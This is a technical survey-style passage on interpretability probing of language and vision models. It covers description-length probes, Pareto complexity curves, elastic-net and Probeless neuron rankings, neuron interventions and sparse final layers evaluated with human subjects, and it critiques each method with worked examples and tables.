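The definition still ignores how many examples it takes to find the best predictor. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that cost by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. A sender has the activation vectors and the labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, the sender can transmit a label in −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gives it. The receiver has no trained probe at first, so they proceed as follows:

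1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, at log₂(K) bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, using the same random seed.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label. The score, called the online code length, is the total number of bits sent.

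Suppose a researcher compares two layers using 16 texts with sentiment labels. For each block, the table shows the code length and the probability that the current probe gives each correct label.

| Labels | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe, 2.0 bits | no probe, 2.0 bits |
| 3–4 | 0.80, 0.6 bits | 0.50, 2.0 bits |
| 5–8 | 0.90, 0.6 bits | 0.60, 2.9 bits |
| 9–16 | 0.95, 0.6 bits | 0.80, 2.6 bits |
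| Total | 3.8 bits | 9.5 bits |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 16 bits. A final probe trained on all 16 texts might be equally accurate on both layers, but layer B's code is two and a half times as long because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

The choice of λ affects this score more than it affects accuracy. An unpenalised logistic probe trained on only a few early labels can become extremely confident. If it gives a correct label a probability of 0.001, that label alone adds about 10 bits. A suitable penalty prevents this. Choosing λ by cross-validation on the labels already sent adds no bits, since the receiver can repeat the procedure. Trying eight values on the whole dataset and telling the receiver which was best adds only 3 bits.

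### The ELMo control tasks in bits

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's vectors for individual words, without context. Accuracy is in per cent and code length in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
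|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, encoding the real labels takes about 0.1 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe. The code for the control labels is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones, although accuracy differs by less than 6 points. A probe that stored an arbitrary label for each word could not have produced such a short code for the real task.

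On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real task, but the control code is still 1.7 times as long as the real one. Voita and Titov describe this as a case where accuracy is wrong, which is a little unfair because layer 0 lacks the context that some real labels depend on, so the control labels should be more predictable there. The longer code shows that the probe needs far more data to learn the control labels.

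They repeated the experiment with ten probes, varying the number of hidden layers and their width. On layer 0, eight probes were more accurate on the control task than on the real task, and two were less accurate, but the control code was longer for all ten. The real code ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits, while the control code ranged from 275 to 438 and was longer for narrower probes. The choice of probe therefore changed the size of the gap between the codes, but not which code was longer.

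Changing the random seed also affected accuracy more than it affected code length. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, but with another, layer 2 was ahead by 97.48% to 97.38%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter code, whereas layer 2 had higher selectivity. Description length does not settle this disagreement, since layer 1's code may be shorter partly because word identity is easier to read there.

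### Charging for the weights

Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, sends the weights as well as the labels. The number of bits needed to send a weight depends on a prior, a probability distribution that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The simplest version uses a bell-shaped prior with variance σ² centred on zero, so the number of bits grows with the square of the weight. Minimising the total length is then the same as training with an L2 penalty with λ = 1/(nσ²). A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives an L1 penalty instead. The prior fixes λ, and the penalty per example shrinks as the dataset grows.

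Voita and Titov used a more elaborate prior that favours sparse probes and removes units during training. On layer 1, the real-task probe kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, and the control probe kept 272 and 260. The real-task probe still used 664 of ELMo's 1,024 neurons, so a short description of the labels does not imply that only a few neurons carry the property.

The two codes mostly agree, with some exceptions. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for the random version's second layer (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one's (56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65).

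### More data can reverse the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that both accuracy and description length depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose one layer contains a copy of a balanced yes-or-no label that is wrong 5% of the time, and a probe learns to read it immediately. Another layer encodes the label exactly, but in a form that takes 1,000 examples to learn. With the noisy layer, each label takes about 0.29 bits to encode. With the slow layer, each of the first 1,000 labels takes 1 bit and the rest take none. The noisy layer therefore gives the shorter code for datasets of up to about 3,500 labels, and the slow layer does for larger ones.

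Their alternative, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a tolerance that the researcher sets. At a tolerance of 0.1 bits per label, the slow layer has a surplus of 900 bits, and the noisy layer never reaches the target. At 0.3 bits, the slow layer has a surplus of 700 bits, and the noisy layer has none. The ranking still depends on the tolerance, which the researcher has to choose openly.

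Researchers still use description length in its original form. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because ordinary probe results depend heavily on hyperparameters, and *PolyPythias* (2025) trains probes with a description-length loss to compare 50 pretraining runs of language models. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length of the uniform code by the online code length to compare datasets of different sizes. This ratio still has the problem that Whitney and colleagues raise, since for the slow layer above it is 1 with 1,000 labels and 10 with 10,000.

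*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series forecasting model, combines the online code with a control task. It counts a probe as selective only if the probe fails to compress the control labels at all. Voita and Titov's ten probes would fail this standard, since all of them compressed the ELMo control labels at least fivefold. Any probe that recognises repeated words can compress those labels, so the standard suits only controls whose labels follow no learnable pattern.

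### A curve instead of a single penalty

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that optimising accuracy or simplicity alone gives absurd results. The most accurate probe mainly measures what is in the sentence, and the simplest probes favour representations that reveal only which word is present. They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. The useful probes are those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and they form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, the hypervolume, summarises how well a representation does over the whole range of complexity.

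One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the nuclear norm of its weight matrix W, which has one row per label. The matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a strength called a singular value. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, and their sum is the nuclear norm. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7, and one with only one non-zero singular value, 5, has a nuclear norm of 5. The squared weights add up to 25 in both, so an L2 penalty is the same for both, while a nuclear-norm penalty is smaller for the matrix that uses one direction.

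The nuclear norm penalty works like the lasso, but on singular values. It sets some of them to zero and so reduces the number of directions the probe reads, but each remaining direction can involve every neuron. Rotating the activations leaves the norm unchanged, so a small nuclear norm is not evidence that the probe relies on particular neurons.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each combination of language, task and representation, using λ = 0 and values from about 0.001 to 8. Varying λ traces out the complexity curve, so no single value has to be the right one. *Does My Representation Capture X?* includes the same penalty in its probing software, and *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) uses that software to train 50 probes of varying complexity.

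They criticise description length because its results depend on the prior, which a researcher can choose to favour particular probes. In making this point, they mistakenly equate a penalty on the squared nuclear norm with a normal prior. A normal prior penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 25 in the first example above, while the squared nuclear norm is 49. The criticism still holds, but it also applies to their own method, since a researcher has to choose a measure of complexity.

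Another of their measures is memorisation. They shuffle the labels across all the words in the training text, so two occurrences of the same word can get different labels, and record how many of the shuffled labels a probe can fit. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they measure this on the training set. The measure works for any kind of probe, so they use it on networks with up to five hidden layers. The table gives the hypervolumes for part of speech, with BERT first and fastText second.

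| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

BERT is behind fastText in three languages by nuclear norm but in only one by rank. Scale could explain part of this, because a representation with larger activations needs smaller weights, which lowers the nuclear norm but not the rank. The same problem affects the paper's finding that one-hot vectors beat BERT when the nuclear norm is very small. The one-hot vectors were trained along with the probe, but the penalty covered only the probe's weights W, so the vectors could grow to make up for small weights.

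Pimentel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task. Giving each word its most common label from the training set achieves 86% accuracy in English, which leaves little room for context to help. They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which a probe must identify the word that each word depends on. With memorisation as the measure of complexity, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, and BERT's was also higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, where the training set has only about 3,000 words, fastText's was still slightly higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.25.

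## Ranking neurons by elastic-net weights in translation and language models

Description length and complexity curves rate a whole layer. To find out which neurons matter for a property, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ranked them by their weights in an elastic-net probe, a method they called Linguistic Correlation Analysis (*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, 2018). This method handles dozens of labels at once and ranks every neuron, whereas the search for the sentiment neuron dealt with one yes-or-no property and ended with one unit.

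The elastic-net ranking was applied to LSTM translation systems for English, French and German, and to LSTM language models trained on the same text. Each translation system's encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 2,000 neurons.

### From weights to a ranking

1. Run 20,000 sentences through the network and store the activations for each word. An automatic tagger supplies the labels, such as parts of speech.
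2. Train a softmax probe with an elastic-net penalty.
3. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
4. From each label's list, take the fewest top neurons whose absolute weights add up to a small percentage of that label's total. These neurons start the ranking.
5. Raise the percentage in steps to 100, adding new neurons to the ranking as they appear.

Suppose the absolute weights on four neurons are (4, 3, 2, 1) for "noun" and (0, 1, 0, 9) for "month". The largest weight for each label covers at least 10% of that label's total, so neurons 1 and 4 rank first. Covering 50% adds neuron 2 for "noun", while neuron 4 is still enough for "month". Covering 80% adds neuron 3 for "noun".

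The probe minimises

−(sum over words of log P(correct label)) + λ₁ × sum of |w| + λ₂ × sum of w²

Dalvi and colleagues expected a network to contain both individual neurons that specialise in one property and groups of neurons that jointly represent one. The L1 term suits the individual neurons, and the L2 term suits the groups.

They chose the penalties by hand after comparing accuracies on English part of speech across a grid of values. The probe scored 94.0% without a penalty, 91.3% with only an L2 penalty of 0.01, and 47.7% with only an L1 penalty of 0.01. They settled on 0.00001 for both penalties, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and used these values for every language and property.

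The grid also suggests that their code does not minimise the loss as printed. Summed over 20,000 sentences, the log-probabilities would dwarf an L1 penalty with λ₁ = 0.01, so the penalty would hardly change accuracy. The code presumably averages the error over a batch of words, so anyone who reuses these values with a summed loss will get almost no regularisation.

The probes' accuracy is also less impressive when compared with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label, and unknown words the most frequent label overall. On English part of speech, the table scored 91.6% and the probe on the translation system scored 93.5%. The margin was larger for semantic labels, at 90.1% for the probe against 84.2% for the table. In two of the twelve combinations of network and task, the probe did worse than the table. A neuron that ranks highly for part of speech may therefore mostly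 help the probe to recognise words.

### Keeping only the top or bottom neurons

To test a ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept the top or bottom 10% of neurons and set the others to zero in the test data, without changing the probe. They also retrained the probe on the kept neurons alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and task | All neurons | Top 10%, old probe | Bottom 10%, old probe | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
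|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic labels | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Translation, German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

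The old probe's results are weak evidence for the ranking. The bottom neurons are by definition the ones with the smallest weights, so when the probe can use only those neurons, its weighted sum is close to zero whatever information they contain.

Retraining is a fairer test. For English part of speech in the translation system, it shrinks the accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons from 54 points to 8.5. The top-ranked neurons are still more informative, but the 200 lowest-ranked neurons alone reach 80.6% accuracy. In the German language model, the bottom neurons are poor even after retraining, reaching only 41.7%. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation systems spread information more widely, but note that their translation encoders are bidirectional and their language models unidirectional, which could also explain the difference.

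### A score for choosing the penalties

Durrani and colleagues found choosing the penalties by hand cumbersome and prone to error, so they automated it. For each pair (λ₁, λ₂) on a grid, they train a probe, rank the neurons, and compute

S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l)

Here A_t and A_b are the probe's accuracies, without retraining, when it uses only the top 20% and only the bottom 20% of neurons. A_z is the accuracy of a probe with no penalty and A_l that of the current probe, both using all neurons. α and β are 0.5. The first term raises the score when the top neurons give higher accuracy than the bottom ones, and the second lowers it when the penalty reduces accuracy.

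If the unpenalised probe scores 96%, a mild penalty might give A_l = 95, A_t = 90 and A_b = 20, so S = 35 − 0.5 = 34.5. A stronger penalty might give A_l = 90, A_t = 88 and A_b = 10, so S = 39 − 3 = 36. The search would choose the stronger penalty, even though it lowers the probe's accuracy by 5 points and the top neurons' accuracy by 2. Its score is higher only because the bottom neurons do worse, and a penalty can cause that simply by shrinking their weights, so the score partly rewards sparsity itself.

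The search chose very different penalties for different tasks. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, it chose λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01. For CCG supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,272 labels for how it combines with its neighbours, the L1 penalty was 100 times weaker and the L2 penalty 10,000 times weaker. On part of speech, the original probe scored 90.2% using only the top 20% of BERT's neurons, 28.5% using a random 20%, and 16.9% using the bottom 20%. On CCG, the figures were 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%.

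Durrani and colleagues take the small gaps on CCG to mean that the network spreads complex information over many neurons. But a weakly penalised probe spreads its weights more evenly anyway, so the penalties could explain some of the contrast.

### How many neurons are enough?

To find how few top-ranked neurons a probe needs, Durrani and colleagues next retrained a probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on until its accuracy came within half a point of a probe trained on all neurons. They tested ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, BERT, and XLNet (a transformer the same size as BERT). For each model, they pooled the neurons from all layers. Chunking, the third task in the table, marks where phrases begin and continue.

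| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic labels | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

These sets are small compared with the network, but 400 neurons is still far more than a single sentiment neuron. The counts also depend on the tolerance. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about two points, ELMo needed 153 neurons for part of speech instead of 368.

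They conclude that syntax takes more neurons than word-level properties. A task with 1,272 labels would probably need more neurons than one with 44 even if the labels were equally simple, because each label contributes its own top neurons to the ranking. But the number of labels can't fully explain the difference, since chunking has only 22 labels and still needed more than twice as many neurons as part of speech in three of the four models.

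The sets the paper calls minimal may not be the smallest possible, because the procedure tries only sets from the top of one ranking (provably optimal selection is discussed with the Pythia models). The paper also doesn't retrain a probe on random sets of the same size. That comparison matters because random neurons can also score well. Fan and colleagues later found that a probe on 100 random neurons from a BERT layer averaged 92% on balanced yes-or-no questions about part of speech, while the best of their rankings reached 98%.

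Selecting neurons made the probes much more selective. For part of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 with all neurons to 31.7 with the top 400. Accuracy on the real task barely changed, so accuracy on the control task must have fallen from about 82% to 64%. Durrani and colleagues count this in favour of their neuron selection, but any 400 neurons would give a probe less capacity to memorise words than all 9,984.

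### Concentrated and spread-out properties

For each label, Dalvi and colleagues also counted the top neurons that together make up a quarter of the label's total weight. In the translation systems, nouns, verbs and adjectives each had several dozen such neurons. Sentence-ending punctuation, words such as "when" and "where", and German postpositions each had fewer than ten, and months of the year had only a couple. The words that most strongly activate one of the month neurons are the names of nine months and "presidential".

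Durrani and colleagues similarly found that interjections and the word "to" took few neurons in every model, and plural proper names took many. XLNet needed about as many neurons in total as BERT but fewer for each label, so its neurons were more exclusive to single labels.

These counts describe the probe's weights, and the penalties affect how a probe divides weight among correlated neurons. Most of the concentrated labels also contain only a few words. A probe can predict the label "to" from a single neuron that detects the word "to", and that neuron need not encode anything about grammar.

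Top neurons for part of speech came mostly from low layers and those for CCG from high ones, except in BERT, where every layer contributed. Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe on all layers shows the differences between them more clearly than a separate probe on each, because separate probes often score almost the same. But neighbouring transformer layers have much in common, since each adds its output to the previous layer's, so the instability of near-duplicate neurons may also affect which layers the top neurons come from.

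### A good classifier with a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that these tests use the same kind of probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking. A high or low score may therefore reflect the quality of the classifier rather than the choice of neurons.

They separated the two by pairing each classifier with each ranking. One classifier was the elastic-net probe. The other came from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* by Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), who suspected that rankings by weight are sensitive to correlated neurons, to scale and to regularisation. Their method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations for each label. The matching entries of the fitted means and covariances give the distribution for any subset of neurons, so the classifier needs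 no retraining. The ranking is greedy, starting with the best single neuron and then repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves prediction.

Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons in this way means evaluating 37,175 subsets. Antverg and Belinkov write that a linear probe would need 768! retrainings to do the same, but 768! is the number of possible orderings. A greedy search would need about 295,000 retrainings to rank all 768 neurons, which would still be very slow.

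They added Probeless, a ranking that needs no probe. It computes the mean activation vector for each label value and scores each neuron by the sum of the absolute differences between these means. With two values, such as singular and plural, a neuron's score is the gap between its two means. They also observed that the original pooling for the elastic-net ranking gave each label the same number of neurons regardless of how many it needed, so they instead ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight over all labels.

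The three rankings measure different things. In the earlier example of a neuron that carries only noise, the unpenalised probe gives that neuron as large a weight as the neuron with the property. Probeless ranks the noise neuron last because its mean is the same for every label value. Greedy selection would pick it second, because adding it makes the first neuron more useful. The rankings also differ on near-duplicate neurons. Probeless ranks both copies highly, while greedy selection picks one and gains little by adding the other.

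Antverg and Belinkov tested each classifier with the three rankings, their reversed versions and a random order. They did so on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, using up to 150 neurons. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and every reversed ranking did worse. The rest fell into two patterns:

- The Gaussian classifier with random or even reversed rankings beat the linear probe with its own top neurons, once they used enough neurons. Most of the part-of-speech tasks were in this group. The Gaussian classifier was also less selective, so some of its lead probably came from memorising words.
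- The Gaussian classifier failed, sometimes scoring below the most common label, and the linear probe beat it even with a reversed ranking. In these cases few informative neurons, or none, had roughly normal activations.

Judging the rankings by accuracy alone would have attributed the classifiers' strengths and weaknesses to the rankings. With the classifier held fixed, all three rankings beat the random order by a statistically significant margin. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's top neurons than with its own, but for larger sets its own ranking was better. Probeless was usually worse than both.

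*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) supports the diagnosis of the Gaussian classifier. Adding a neuron can never reduce the information that a set of neurons holds about a label, yet the Gaussian method's estimate sometimes fell as neurons were added. The paper's method, which trains one probe to work with many subsets of neurons, generally beat the elastic-net ranking.

### Changing the ranked neurons inside the model

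Antverg and Belinkov also object that a probe finds information a network encodes but may not use. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They trained several translation systems on different data and, without using any labels, ranked one system's neurons by how closely each matched a neuron in another system. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing the top neurons in the part-of-speech or semantic ranking did less damage than zeroing the top neurons in the unlabelled ranking, but more than zeroing its bottom neurons.

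Zeroing neurons was uninformative in multilingual BERT. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and sometimes a reversed ranking worked better.

They therefore tried to change the attribute instead of deleting it. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they shifted each top-ranked neuron's activation by the difference between its means for past and present verbs, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and declined towards zero down the ranking. They counted a success when the model's output word had the same dictionary form as the original but a changed attribute, so replacing "makes" with "made" would count but replacing it with "prepared" would not.

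Shifting neurons worked much better than zeroing them. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, whereas zeroing the same neurons never did. The table shows the success rate in layer 12 once shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets.

| Attribute | Elastic net | Gaussian | Probeless |
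|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute and layer, and the elastic net had the highest in the other five. The results were much closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless won 11 combinations, the elastic net won eight and five were tied. For English tense, however, the elastic net won in all three layers of both multilingual models and of an English-only BERT.

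Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses, but their experiment favours Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same gap. With a two-valued attribute, no other choice of 50 neurons could produce a larger total shift. This resembles the problem they identified in probing, with the intervention in place of the classifier. A fairer comparison would match the size of the shift across rankings. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, as one would expect from larger shifts.

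A coefficient of 8 also pushes the top neurons far beyond their usual values. As with the sentiment neuron, steering the output by changing these neurons does not show that the model relies on them. The input also included every word the model was predicting, so the experiment tests which neurons matter when BERT reproduces a word, rather than when it infers the tense or number from context.

### Do the rankings agree?

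Fan and colleagues had no list of correct neurons to check against, so they measured how much different rankings agree with each other. They compared the L1, L2, elastic-net, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, and one called IoU. IoU scores a neuron by marking the words on which its activation is above a threshold, then dividing the number of marked words that have the property by the number of words that are marked, have the property, or both.

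They scored agreement in two ways. *AvgOverlap*, described earlier, is the average overlap between a method's top neurons and those of each other method. *NeuronVote* combines the methods' rankings into a consensus ranking, giving a neuron more points the higher each method places it, and then measures how much a method's top neurons overlap with the top of that ranking. The table averages the scores over part-of-speech labels, three layers of BERT, and lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

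| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Among the penalties, the elastic net agreed most with the other methods, with an overlap of 0.258. Two lists of 50 neurons with that overlap have about 21 neurons in common. The paper's headline figure of more than 60% comes from the closest pairs, such as Probeless and the elastic net at 66%.

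The order of the penalties changed in the last layer. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, L2 had a last-layer NeuronVote of 0.51, against 0.38 for the elastic net and 0.35 for L1. XLM-R showed the same reversal. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in these layers are highly correlated, which would suit L2, as in the near-duplicate example. But they fixed both penalty strengths at 0.01 throughout, so the results might be different after tuning.

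### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between methods would be good evidence if they made independent mistakes. But the elastic-net and L1 rankings come from probes that share a penalty term of the same strength, and they overlapped by as much as 0.64. An overlap of that size adds 0.13 to an average over five other methods, about half of L1's score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and recommend including methods with different theoretical bases.

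Different methods can also share a mistake because they use the same data. If plural nouns in a dataset tend to come late in the sentence, a neuron that tracks position could rank highly for grammatical number under every method in the table.

A ranking that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily wrong either. By Fan and colleagues' scores, the Gaussian ranking agreed with the others barely more than chance, yet Antverg and Belinkov found that it picked the best small sets of neurons for probing. In Fan and colleagues' test, a probe on L2's top 30 neurons scored 95%, compared with 93% for L1 and 92% for Probeless, although L2 agreed less with the other methods than L1 or Probeless did. Fan and colleagues consider such scores biased towards rankings that come from probes. That bias may exist, but it wouldn't explain why L2 beats L1, since both come from the same kind of probe.

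A high agreement score suggests that a neuron's rank does not depend on one method's assumptions. It is useful for choosing which neurons to study first, but it can't rule out a confounded dataset or show that the network uses the neuron.

The disagreement is sharper in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which compares the neurons an L1 probe selects for telling human-written from machine-written text with the neurons that individually separate the two kinds of text well. The two sets barely overlap. The paper's reasons for preferring L1 are that a smaller set is easier to interpret and less likely to contain near-duplicates. These are good reasons to use L1 to find a compact set, but they don't justify treating the neurons it leaves out as irrelevant.

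### Rankings judged by intervention

Other studies from 2026 assess neurons by the effect of changing them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sets one neuron at a time to zero in a language model's attention heads, which move information between words, and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. It compares this with a ranking by information gain, which is how much uncertainty about the label falls when you know which of eight bins a neuron's activation is in. The two can disagree because information gain depends only on the activations and labels, not on how the rest of the model uses the neuron.

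A large drop may also mean that a neuron matters to the model in general. *CRANE* (2026), which looks for neurons specific to one language in multilingual models, therefore masks a candidate set and checks whether performance falls more in the target language than in others. Antverg and Belinkov's requirement that a word keep its dictionary form served the same purpose.

The replacement value also matters, because zero is a natural choice for a neuron that is usually inactive but an extreme value for one whose activations are always around 5. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each activation with a typical value from the other languages. The paper uses this intervention to match its definition of a language neuron, which compares whole distributions of activations, and notes that zero suits rival methods based only on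 whether a neuron is active. Each intervention may therefore favour rankings based on similar assumptions, so a comparison is more convincing if the same ranking performs best under both.

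## Sparse linear layers on image features, tested on people

Many researchers prefer sparse weights because they expect people to understand them better. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes this as a common claim about lasso models and connects it to a strict idea of transparency, that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. The tests of neuron rankings in translation and language models measured accuracy and effects on output, not whether people understood the weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested this expectation on people, mostly with image classifiers.

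### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear. In ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn an image into 2,048 activations, which Wong and colleagues call features. The last layer uses about two million weights to score the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

Wong and colleagues freeze everything before the last layer, standardise the features and refit the last layer with an elastic net. The mathematics is the same as for a softmax probe, but the refitted layer produces the model's predictions. If a feature has a weight of zero for every class, it cannot affect the output. The usual worry that a network may not use what a probe finds therefore applies to the original model but not to the refitted one.

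They fit the layer for 100 values of λ, starting with the smallest that makes every weight zero and shrinking by about 7% each step to a thousandth of that value. As λ falls, more features enter the layer. For ImageNet, which has over a million training images, all 100 fits took about six hours on one graphics processor. They then choose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best, giving up some accuracy to use fewer features.

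The timing tests used an elastic net penalty that was 99% L1. If the main experiments used the same mix, the layer behaves almost like a lasso, and its choice between two near-duplicate features may be arbitrary.

### Accuracy and features per class

The sparse ImageNet layer used 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. The table also shows the results of keeping only each class's largest weights (ten for images, five for text), or only the others, without refitting. The "robust" network was trained on images altered to cause mistakes, which tends to produce features that people recognise more easily. Places-10 is a set of ten kinds of scene, and the text classifiers are versions of BERT.

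| Data and network | Dense, all | Dense, top | Dense, others | Sparse, all | Sparse, top | Sparse, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10, standard | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| SST sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

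On SST, looking only at a dense layer's largest weights would be seriously misleading, because the top five features alone score barely above chance and the classifier does just as well without them. To see how this can happen, suppose ten features have weights of 1 and the other 2,038 have weights of 0.1. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the top ten add 10 to the variance of the class score and the others add 20.4, so the ten largest weights account for only about a third of the variance.

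In Wong and colleagues' results for Places-10, the dense layer's top ten features do slightly better than all 2,048. This contradicts their claim that the top features of dense layers consistently fail to capture the model's performance. The top features of sparse layers can also fail to capture it. In three of the paper's twelve toxicity classifiers, the sparse layer's top five features scored exactly 50%, which is chance.

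The other features may still contain the information despite the low scores in the last column. As with the sentiment neuron, testing this would require refitting without the top features.

### Can people predict the model?

If people see a picture of an aeroplane, they will guess that the model's answer is "aeroplane" without needing any explanation. Wong and colleagues therefore never named the class. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they built tasks for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as follows:

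1. Pick five features at random from those whose weight for the class is more than 5% of the largest.
2. Show each feature as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, with its weight on a scale of 0 to 100.
3. Show three photographs to which the model gives different probabilities of being in the class. One is in the top 0.01% of all test images, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th.
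4. Ask which photograph best matches the five patterns. The correct answer is the one with the highest probability, whether or not the model is right about it.

Five workers answered each of the 1,000 tasks for each layer, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the group's answer. The model was the robust ResNet-50, and its sparse layer used about 39 features per class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 33.3%.

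| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| Correct photograph is from the class | 44.0 | 72.2 |
| Correct photograph is from another class | 30.6 | 57.3 |

The last row is the most convincing because it shows that people predicted the model's behaviour on images outside the class. The averages imply that they did so in about 60% of the tasks.

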